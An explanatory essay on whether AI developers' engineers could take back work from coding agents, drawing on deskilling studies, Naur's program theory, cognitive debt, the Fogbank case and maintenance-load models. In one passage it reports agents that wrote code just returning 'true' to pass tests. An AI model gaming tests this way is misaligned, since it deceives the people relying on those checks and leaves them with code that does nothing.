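A medical study directly measured how experts perform without AI once they are used to having it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. After that, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

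The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If this was skill fade, it happened quickly, within about three months, to doctors with decades of practice.

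There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the whole cause, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors' workload, and perhaps the kind of patient they saw, changed around the time AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues still found the fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything and had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

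After AI was introduced, doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used it, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. The difference could be chance, but this kind of AI raises detection in randomised trials, so one would have expected an increase. This suggests that something else was lowering detection in the second period, whether or not doctors used AI.

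Lack of practice does not explain the fall very well either. The doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they had hardly stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who come to rely on AI are less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. This is more like a bad habit than forgetting. An engineer with a similar habit might skim a code change because an agent usually catches the bugs. Such a habit could form well before any skill had faded, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

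A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They recorded the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a somewhat cruder measure than the Polish one. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI were about the same, so they had not lost skill or clearly gained any.

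Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. If so, their results offer limited reassurance to a company whose engineers have handed over most of their coding.

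*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one. The medical evidence, with one disputed finding of deskilling and one negative result, is a reason for AI developers to test their engineers, but it can't be used to estimate how fast their skills will fade.

### Pilots without the flight computer

Aviation has had computers that take over thinking tasks for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which does most of the navigation.

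The 16 pilots were rusty at flying by hand but made few serious errors, even though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display's steering guidance switched off. They did much worse at navigating without the computer. Only one flew the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which they should have given up the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Most could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next.

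Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic warnings and gave the pilots faulty instruments. With one exception, every pilot noticed and mentioned each fault, but finding the cause was harder. When a heading indicator went wrong, only nine of the 16 worked out what had happened, and when an altimeter lagged, 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. In the last test, all the airspeed readings were wrong. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 of the 16 also flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

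An engineer without agents would probably be in a similar position to the pilots. Noticing that a test has failed or a service has stopped responding is easy, but tracing the cause through thousands of lines of code is much harder. Debugging was also where the people with AI fell furthest behind in the trial with Trio. Both groups did badly at diagnosis, even though the pilots had long careers behind them and the developers were learning something new.

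Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, which limits what their results show about whether skills fade. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings, and three did not report considerable training in it. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

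In the 2014 study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues take this to mean that people keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, although inattentive pilots may simply fly worse. If the researchers are right, an engineer who works through an agent's reasoning will keep more skill than one who only checks that the tests pass. Working through the reasoning is hard with several agents running at once.

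### How quickly lost skills come back

Some research supports the Anthropic engineer who expected lost skills to come back. In *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994) tested how well former soldiers relearned their old job when the US Army recalled them for an exercise in 1993. The soldiers had been out of active service for seven months to more than ten years. After a five-day refresher course, 75% of those who had once served a full tour passed a test of job knowledge. Time away made no systematic difference to their scores before the course or to how much they gained from it.

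This is better news for engineers who wrote code for ten years before agents arrived than for recent graduates. Among soldiers who had left the active army after initial training, only 53% passed. A graduate who has always worked with agents is more like these soldiers, or may be worse off, since someone who never learned to debug would have to learn it for the first time.

Wisher and colleagues limited their conclusions to procedural skills, which mostly consist of following known steps, whereas debugging depends much more on working out what to do. The soldiers also had up-to-date instructors, but at an AI developer the senior people who would have to run the refresher course may be out of practice themselves.

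An experiment with a more complex task is also fairly encouraging. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (*A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, 2025) trained 81 students for five hours on a computer simulation of an oil-rig rescue, which they performed both alone and in teams of three. When the students returned after an average of 73 days, team performance had dropped, but it dropped less if they first practised a little alone. In earlier research that Arthur and colleagues review, people lost very little of a similar skill over eight weeks, and teams that had become worse at coordinating soon recovered.

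Students who spent five hours on a simulation differ greatly from engineers who maintain the code that trains a frontier model. But Arthur and colleagues point out that complex skills may seem to survive a break well partly because a long test gives people time to get used to the task again. This applies to programming too, since a rusty engineer might be slow and clumsy in the morning and fairly competent by the end of the day.

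How much relearning helps an AI developer depends on how long it has to do without agents. If a government order took them away for three months, a week of retraining would use up about a thirteenth of that time, and most of the veterans could probably write and debug code reasonably well for the rest. If the agents went down while an important service was failing, relearning would hardly help. The engineers on duty would have to rely on the skill they had kept, because the emergency might well be over before they could relearn the rest.

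## Whether anyone still understands systems that agents built

AI developers probably already run agent-built systems that no person understands well. The evidence is mostly interviews with engineers, since no developer appears to have measured it. Retraining would not solve the problem, because a refresher course could restore an engineer's ability to debug but could not teach them why their company's data-export program retries a failed job three times, or what else would break if they changed that number. Similarly, excellent engineers who join a new company bring general coding skill but don't yet know its systems.

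There may never have been anyone who understood a system that agents wrote. People who write a system themselves at least understand it at first, though they may later forget how it works or leave.

### A program's theory

The classic argument that this knowledge matters more than the code is *Programming as Theory Building*, by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985). Naur held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. People have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a payroll program can explain what each part handles in the real world and why it is written that way, and can see how best to change it when the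 tax rules change.

In the first of Naur's two cases, a group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The first group gave them the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice. Even so, in several major instances the second group proposed patches that ignored features the documentation discussed at length and would have ruined the compiler's simple design. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested easy solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without such advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

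The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years, since it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

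Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program can keep producing useful results, and people notice the problem only when they want to change the program and nobody can do so intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have its theory. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. By his definition, a program was never alive if agents wrote it without anyone following the work.

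Two cases are not much evidence, and "strictly impossible" is too strong if it means that strangers can never learn to maintain old code. Naur himself allowed that a new team might build its own theory, but even then an AI developer would have reason to worry, because building it would take great effort and it might not quite match the code.

His argument also leaves open whether an agent could hold a program's theory. He thought nobody could write a theory down as rules, because it depends on seeing similarities between situations, much as people recognise faces. But computers now recognise faces without anyone writing down the rules. An agent that can change a program well and explain the change would seem to meet most of Ryle's test. If so, the theory of a system built by agents is available to the developer only while it has those agents.

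### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses Naur's idea to explain what AI may be doing to programming teams. Storey (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap that builds up between a system's structure, as it changes, and the team's shared understanding of how and why the system works and how they can change it. The name is modelled on technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, but a team can have a lot of cognitive debt even if its code is clean.

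*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team in Storey's entrepreneurship course that got stuck in the eighth week, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey went through it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

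Storey argues that writing code by hand, even bad code, takes effort, and that programmers form at least a partial picture of the system while they do it. Someone who accepts an agent's code can skip that effort, and the team may not notice what it is missing. She cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt AI's answers with little scrutiny become more confident even when the answers are wrong.

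Several readers objected that cognitive debt is just the result of poor discipline, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and good tests would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI has made new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately. This reply seems fair for AI developers, since they are competing with each other and have strong reasons not to hold back.

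Storey's evidence is thin, because students building a product in one semester might have got stuck without AI, and she gives no figure for how much of their code AI had written. She also accepts that cognitive debt existed before AI. No single person ever understood the whole of a large system, and a team needs only enough shared understanding to change it safely. She thinks AI has made the debt grow faster and become harder to detect. It is still unclear how much understanding is enough, and Storey reports that some people think teams often don't need any, just as managers have always had to trust their staff.

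Storey lists some warning signs: developers become reluctant to change the system, changes have unexpected results, newcomers struggle to get up to speed, and people lose track of who knows what.

### Code that nobody owns at OpenAI

Something like this is happening at OpenAI, according to engineers there interviewed for a July 2026 article in the publication Every. Emma Tang leads a team that maintains the infrastructure for moving, analysing and securing the data from all the company's products. Her team was handling five to ten times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) as a year earlier.

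A good share of this code comes from people in non-technical jobs, who can now have Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write it. Some submit jobs for Apache Flink, which analyses continuous streams of data, without knowing Flink. When the code breaks, the person who submitted it often doesn't understand it well enough to help, so Tang's team has to deal with it. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," she said. Reliability problems, such as late data and dashboards that fail to load, have become more common.

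This is less bad than it sounds, because Tang's engineers know Flink and the rest of their platform. They don't know the particular job, but the person who asked for it can presumably still tell them what it was for. OpenAI could also do without some of this code. Until recently, someone in operations who wanted a custom app had to find an engineer to build it, so the company must have managed without many of the apps it has now. But these apps use the same data systems as everything else, and a badly built one can slow down a service that other people need.

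Agents also repair systems without anyone following what they do. One night, an agent on a researcher's laptop reported a failed data export on the company's Slack. The researcher and James Katz, the infrastructure engineer on call, were both asleep. The agent investigated the failure, tried various fixes and had the data ready by morning. It had posted a commentary as it worked, so Katz could have read about the repair afterwards. But he would have missed the incidental learning that, according to Anthropic's engineers, debugging by hand used to bring.

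People at OpenAI still look at code. On the small team that maintains the company's internal data-analysis agent, human reviewers see every pull request, though only after Codex has helped test and document it and a separate bot has reviewed it. They concentrate on changes that are large, risky or crucial to reliability. Reviewers learn something about the system this way, though probably less than authors used to. Venkat Venkataramani, who is in charge of keeping OpenAI's infrastructure running, expects engineers to move from reviewing code to reviewing prompts and then plans. If he is right, they will know what they asked for and roughly how the system is meant to work, but nothing about the code itself.

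Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a three-engineer team at StrongDM, a security software company. The team's rules forbid people to write or review code, so the engineers write specifications and test scenarios and leave the rest to agents. The article predicts that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. This is too pessimistic as long as other agents can investigate. If agents became unavailable, it would be about right, at least until somebody had spent some time reading the code.

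### Asking the model instead of a colleague

Knowledge of a system used to spread through a company because people had to ask each other about it, but now they can ask the model. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff, one employee reported asking far more questions than before, but putting 80–90% of them to Claude. About half of those interviewed had noticed no change in how they worked with colleagues. One senior engineer was sad to get fewer questions from junior staff, but admitted that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

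By June 2026, the team that builds Claude Code normally asked Claude first. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes how the team works, based on a talk by its director of engineering, Fiona Fung. Engineers with a question about some code used to look for the person who wrote it. This is less useful now that Claude contributes to every change, and Fung could not remember seeing one made without it in the previous four months. The team also plans less in design documents and more through prototypes and pull request discussions.

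New members of Fung's team become productive much faster than a year ago, and engineers ship real code within their first week. Storey counts slow onboarding as a sign of cognitive debt, but fast onboarding is probably no longer even a rough sign that a team understands its own software. A newcomer who can ask Claude may be able to ship code in a week even if nobody on the team could have explained the system.

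Naur thought that newcomers had to work closely with people who already had the theory. Newcomers who ask Claude instead may still learn a good deal about the system, but their colleagues don't find out what the newcomers know. An engineer who has never asked anyone about the billing system also will not know whom to wake when it fails at night.

Fung still looks for engineers with deep systems expertise, and hired for it when her team needed to run Claude Code on the web. These engineers would be best placed to work out an unfamiliar system from its code, but they would have to start from the beginning if nobody had understood it before them.

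### Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme is a well-documented case of an organisation having to recover lost know-how. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. It shut the production plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, found that NNSA no longer knew how. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

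NNSA considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped it, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it discovered problems with the final batches, and a crash programme did not fix them in time. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

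The new team had reconstructed the process from old records. According to a Los Alamos journal article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, they made a purer material than the original, then found that the warhead needed the impurity. Evidently they could not tell from the records that the impurity mattered. Programmers can make the same kind of mistake when they tidy up old code, for example by removing a two-second pause that looks pointless but that another system needs.

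NNSA denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. Its statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), described the difficulties as normal for any new production line but conceded that the loss of experienced staff had made things harder. GAO also blamed bad management. The new plant opened about a year late, almost exactly as late as the warhead, and NNSA had made too little use of a pilot plant where it could have practised. Lost knowledge therefore accounts for only part of the $69 million.

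Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), argued that a country could lose far more than the ability to make one material. Designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often could not write down. If the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

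Their best evidence is the Soviet atomic bomb. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. They also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how doesn't explain the whole delay. But Britain, which had several scientists who had worked on the American bomb, also took longer than the original project.

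Even the people who made the first atomic bomb underestimated the practical work. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that an early plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Understanding of a codebase should be much easier to recover than the process for making Fogbank was. Code is an exact description of what a computer has to do, and no written account of a chemical process is as complete. A company can also keep running a program that nobody understands, as Naur pointed out, whereas NNSA could make no Fogbank until it had relearned the process. An engineer can often change a line of code, run the tests and see within minutes what the change did.

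The comparison is closer for an AI developer's most expensive work. Suppose an agent chose an unusual setting for a large training run and nobody knows why. Engineers could try leaving it out of some small runs, but if the setting mattered only at full scale, they might have to pay for another large run to find out.

### Whether agents' documentation would be enough

NNSA might have had less trouble if it had kept better records. An AI developer is likely to have plenty of records, because an agent can write in seconds the documentation that people tend to put off. Anthropic's staff named documentation as one of the useful but tedious jobs they would not have done without Claude.

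Agents also give engineers a reason to write down what they know. In August 2025 an Anthropic engineer said they did some tasks themselves because they knew things about their team's codebase that Claude did not. At OpenAI, engineers now put such knowledge into instructions for Codex. According to Every, Molly O'Connor, who works on the data platform, used to fix an incident and move on, but now she may also update the shared instructions so that Codex can fix similar problems itself. Katz's team wrote instructions that let Codex query the data-export system, and the instructions became so popular that he had to write guidance for parts of the system that no one had documented before. Anyone who took over from Katz would have this guidance, which they would not have had if OpenAI had never used agents.

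An engineer under pressure could follow these instructions as an agent would, only more slowly, if the error was familiar and the instructions listed the steps to fix it. But people who write for an agent can take its abilities for granted. An engineer would need to know SQL, the language for querying databases, to do by hand the export that Katz's instructions let users do without writing any. An agent can also search many pages in the time a person takes to find the right one, so documentation that suits an agent may be far too long for someone whose service is down.

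If the failure were new, the engineer would have to understand the system, including the reasons behind its design, well enough to work out a fix. An engineer can see from the data-export program's code that it retries a failed job three times, but may not be able to see that a fourth attempt once overloaded a database. Storey uses the term "intent debt" for missing records of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. She advises teams to record these when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

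An agent could record every decision as it made it, along with the options it rejected, which few human programmers have the patience to do. The pull-request discussions on Fung's team may also preserve some of the reasons for decisions. But if nobody recorded a reason at the time, an agent asked for it later may give one that is plausible but wrong, and a reader would have trouble spotting the error.

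Agents sometimes write code for no good reason. StrongDM's agents at one point wrote code that just returned "true", which passed the tests but did nothing useful. An engineer who found similar code in a large system might spend hours trying to work out its purpose.

Storey also argues that much of the benefit of writing an explanation is the understanding the writer gains, so a team with excellent documents written by agents may only appear to understand its system. Some practitioners disagree, and think AI can bring out knowledge that people would otherwise never have put into words. Both could be true, since a document may help its readers even if nobody learned anything by writing it. But reading alone has limits, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still stresses mentoring and deliberately passing on lessons that people can't find in manuals or databases.

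Naur's two cases suggest how much documentation would help an AI developer's staff. The programmers who inherited the compiler without advice from the people who wrote it kept working on it for years, and its design decayed slowly. An AI developer could tolerate that if it had to work without agents for a few months. The programmers who ran the monitoring system also had documentation, but they regularly got stuck and had to call the people who had worked on it from the start, and a system that agents built may have no such people.

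## Whether the remaining staff could maintain so much code

Agents have probably written more code than an AI developer's staff could maintain, even if every engineer had stayed in practice and knew the systems well. Bainbridge's operators did not have this problem, because an automated plant stays about the same size. If ten people could run it by hand before it was automated, ten practised people could still do so afterwards. But a codebase grows as agents add to it, and somebody has to maintain the additions for as long as the company uses them.

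How far short the staff would fall depends on how much of the code is worth keeping and how much work each piece needs. Researchers have studied the work per piece in several ways since 2025, but estimates of the share worth keeping are mostly guesswork.

### Shore's model

James Shore, a software consultant, assumes in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (2026) that each month a team spends writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days in every later year.

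In Shore's model, a new team spends all its time on features at first, but maintenance takes about a third of its time after one year, more than half after 31 months and nearly 90% after ten years. If the code took half as much time to maintain, maintenance would reach half of the team's time after 68 months, and if it took twice as much, after only 10.

Shore then supposes that the team starts using an AI agent after three years. In his most pessimistic case, the agent doubles the amount of code but also doubles the work of maintaining each piece. The team produces far more at first, but after five months its output is back to its earlier level, and it soon falls below what it would have been without the agent. If the agent's code is as easy to maintain as the team's own, the gain lasts longer but is gone after 19 months.

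In another version of the gloomy case, the team gives up the agent after two years. It loses the extra speed at once but still has to maintain all the extra code, so its output of new features drops well below that of a team that never had an agent. Output then recovers slightly, presumably because the agent's last code gets past its first year, when it takes the most work to maintain. After ten years, the team is about five percentage points worse off than if it had never used the agent, but about five points better off than if it had kept it.

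The team escapes the trap only if each piece of code becomes proportionally easier to maintain, so an agent that doubles the amount of code must also halve the work of maintaining each piece. A team that gives up such an agent returns to where it would have been without it.

These curves probably understate how much losing its agents would disrupt an AI developer. In Shore's model, the agent speeds up only the writing of new code, though he acknowledges that AI could also speed up maintenance. At an AI developer, agents do both kinds of work. The engineers may never feel overloaded while the agents are available, but if the agents were withdrawn, the engineers would immediately have to take over the agents' share of the maintenance and would also write new code more slowly.

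### Ten engineers and five times the code

Ten engineers who each work 240 days a year have 2,400 working days between them. If they write code by hand for a year, they produce 120 person-months of it. By Shore's figures, that code will need 1,200 days of maintenance the next year, which is half the team's time.

Suppose agents had let the team produce five times as much code. Maintaining it would take 6,000 days the next year, two and a half times as many as the whole team could work. The same code would still need 3,000 days the year after that, even if nobody had added a line. The load would stay at 1,200 days only if each piece of code took a fifth as much time to maintain.

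| Code produced in a year | Maintenance per person-month's worth of code | Total maintenance next year | Share of the team's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as by hand | 10 days | 1,200 days | 50% |
| Five times as much | 10 days | 6,000 days | 250% |
| Five times as much | 5 days | 3,000 days | 125% |
| Five times as much | 4 days | 2,400 days | 100% |
| Five times as much | 2 days | 1,200 days | 50% |

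Nearly every input here is an assumption. Shore's figures of 10 and 5 days are what he imagines a crowd of 50 developers might answer, though he says they fit what he has seen in a career spent with start-ups that had slowed drastically five to nine years in. The factor of five is only an illustration. The calculation also leaves out code from earlier years, which would add to the load, and assumes that the team spent the whole year on new code, which would be possible only if it had hardly any old code to maintain.

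The most doubtful step is assuming that five times as much code takes five times as much work to maintain. The same calculation, applied to Anthropic's 45-fold growth in code per engineer, would give a team more than 22 times as large, which is a good reason not to estimate maintenance work from the number of lines.

### Code that nobody has to keep

It is safer to start from how long people would have needed to write the code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how three engineers at OpenAI built an internal product in five months by having Codex write all the code, about a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, which would have been about 150 person-months. By Shore's figures, that much code needs 1,500 days of maintenance in the following year. The team has since grown to seven engineers, who have about 1,680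 working days a year between them. If they did nothing else, they could just about maintain those five months of output by hand, but not a full year of it.

Even this is probably too high, because the million lines include tests, documentation and internal tools as well as the product. Out-of-date documentation doesn't stop anything from working. The team could also do without some of its tools, just as OpenAI could do without many of its staff's custom apps. Engineers could delete any tests that became a nuisance, but they would need good tests even more if they had to change code they did not write.

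Some code adds many lines to a company's total but almost no maintenance work, because it is never meant to last. The programmer's blog post *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* describes one-off programs that the writer runs once for an answer and usually does not read. If the writer needs one again six months later, it is easier to have an agent generate a new one than to repair the old one. Without an agent, an engineer who needed an old script again would have to repair it, rewrite it by hand or manage without it.

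The same post is much more pessimistic about code that has to last for decades, and expresses doubt that anyone could meaningfully maintain 30,000 lines of dense AI code a day. No AI developer appears to have published how much of its code is disposable.

### How much work AI-written code needs

The evidence gives little reason to expect agents' code to need only a fifth as much maintenance as human code. If it did, the volume of that code would not matter.

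*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor with agent features, with changes in 1,380 projects that had similar earlier activity but did not adopt it. The adopters produced much more code, but only for the first two months. They also had lasting increases of 30% in the number of possible faults flagged by an automatic checker and 42% in a score for how hard the code is to follow.

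Most of this happened because the codebases grew. Once He and colleagues allowed for size, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. In Shore's terms, each piece of code took about as much work to maintain as before, or slightly more, rather than a fifth as much, and there was more of it. But the typical project in the sample had only three contributors, and the period studied ended in August 2025, so the result may not apply to a large company with better models and compulsory reviews.

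Agents that submit whole changes by themselves seem to have a similar effect. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39% after projects adopted these agents. Complexity rose even in projects that already used AI editors, where agents brought no lasting gain in output. But complexity in those projects was already unusually high two months before the first recorded agent change, so agents may not have caused all of the rise.

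Code with a high complexity score also may not take more work to maintain. For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of real programs and had agents write them again. They then gave agents a further task that built on either the rewritten code or the human original, both of which had passed the same tests. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the agents did worse when they built on agents' code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The usual complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better. Agents did all the follow-up work, so the experiment does not show how people would have done.

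*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to testing a takeover. Its experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, one group added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to develop either AI-assisted or unassisted code further, without using AI themselves. Those who received AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in how long they took or in the quality of what they produced.

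This is reassuring about the code's maintainability but less so about the total work, since five times as much code needs five times the work even if it is as easy to maintain as code written by people. The experiment also took place in late 2024, when people wrote code alongside an assistant and presumably understood most of it. Borg and colleagues note that their results predate agents.

### What happens to agents' code after people accept it

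Several studies have tracked how soon agents' code in open-source projects is changed, and their results disagree. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that files created by agents received about half as many changes in their first month as files created by people. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) also found no sign that people soon throw agents' code away. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 projects and found that agents' lines changed about as often as human ones, but that corrections such as bug fixes were 49% more frequent, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 112%.

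Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman and colleagues analysed their data in 88 ways. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works with little supervision, the comparison with human code depended on the method. When the team applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the finding about corrections depended on how they classified the reasons for each change.

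How often people change code is a poor guide to how much maintenance it needs. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may leave agents' files alone because they find them hard to understand, or because nobody uses them. Counts of bug fixes are somewhat more informative, and they suggest that agents' code needs a bit more repair than human code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) checked whether later changes repaired the earlier ones. Fixes within 30 days were rare, at 3.7% for agents' changes and 2.3% for people's, but the odds of one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

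Who does this work now matters more for a takeover. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that made the original change also made about 70% of the fixes. But Sawada and colleagues counted every later change to a file, and found that people made 83% of them. Both studies use code from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. If people still do most of the maintenance, withdrawing the agents would leave most of the maintainers in place. That is very unlikely to be true at Anthropic, where Claude now writes nearly all the code, so its engineers would inherit far more work than those on these open-source projects.

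### Cleaning up and abandoning code

Agents also remove problems. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined about 300,000 changes that AI tools made to public code. The tools introduced 432,748 "code smells", which are signs of untidy code such as unused variables, but removed 439,817. They did worse on serious problems, introducing about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed. So agents may keep a codebase tidy but leave engineers with more of the faults that take the most thought to repair.

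Engineers on Lopopolo's team at first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but the agents produced it faster than they could remove it. The team then wrote down its rules for good code and had other agents find and fix violations. An engineer can review most of these fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo says that the approach has worked well so far, but that nobody knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over the years.

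The clean-up makes a takeover easier because engineers would inherit a tidier codebase. Lopopolo's team also makes its agents keep the program in strictly separated layers, so a person repairing one part should have to think less about the rest. But the team organizes the code primarily for Codex to follow, and accepts that it doesn't always suit human taste. Without the agents, the engineers would also have to go back to cleaning up the code themselves on Fridays, which had already failed when the codebase was smaller.

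Written instructions for agents may help too. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that after projects began using agents, complexity rose by 27% in those that kept such instructions with their code and by 53% in those that did not. Teams that write instructions are probably more careful in other ways, so the instructions may account for only part of the difference. Even a large reduction of this kind would leave the work of maintaining each piece of code well above a fifth of what it was.

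The stronger reply is that a developer could abandon much of the code. Companies already have more maintenance than they can do, and Shore suspects that his clients coped partly by leaving some bugs unfixed and some components out of date. In the example, the team of ten engineers has 2,400 days for 6,000 days of work. Even if it stopped adding features, it would have to abandon 60% of the new code. That might be bearable if most of the code were one-off experiments and dashboards that few people open. If only half were disposable, the rest would need 3,000 days, a quarter more than the team has.

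The engineers would also have to work out which 60% to drop, and cognitive debt makes that harder because they may not know what depends on what. They could switch off a program that looks unused and wait for someone to complain. This works well for a dashboard, but it is risky for a program that does nothing for months and then is needed to recover a training run when a machine fails.

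## Whether engineers still need the old skills

Engineers at AI developers will probably still need to read code and find faults in it, but many may never again have to write much of it by hand. If their usual agents failed, another AI model could often take over better than people could, which weakens the premise that people must be able to take over. But in some cases, withdrawing the agents would leave a developer with no model to use, and some faults might pass from one model to the next.

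One engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff dismissed the worry about getting rusty, saying it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was before Claude 3.5, a model from 2024.

### Agents as the new compilers

Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which lists a processor's instructions one by one, or even set switches by hand. Compilers let them use more readable languages, such as C or Java, by translating the code for them. In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar argues that skill in assembly became irrelevant once compilers were good enough, and that nobody now wants to go back. Haldar sees a large language model (LLM) as a compiler that turns English into ordinary code. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer whom manton quotes in *Read the code* (2026), expects people to stop reviewing AI-written code, just as they don't review a compiler's output.

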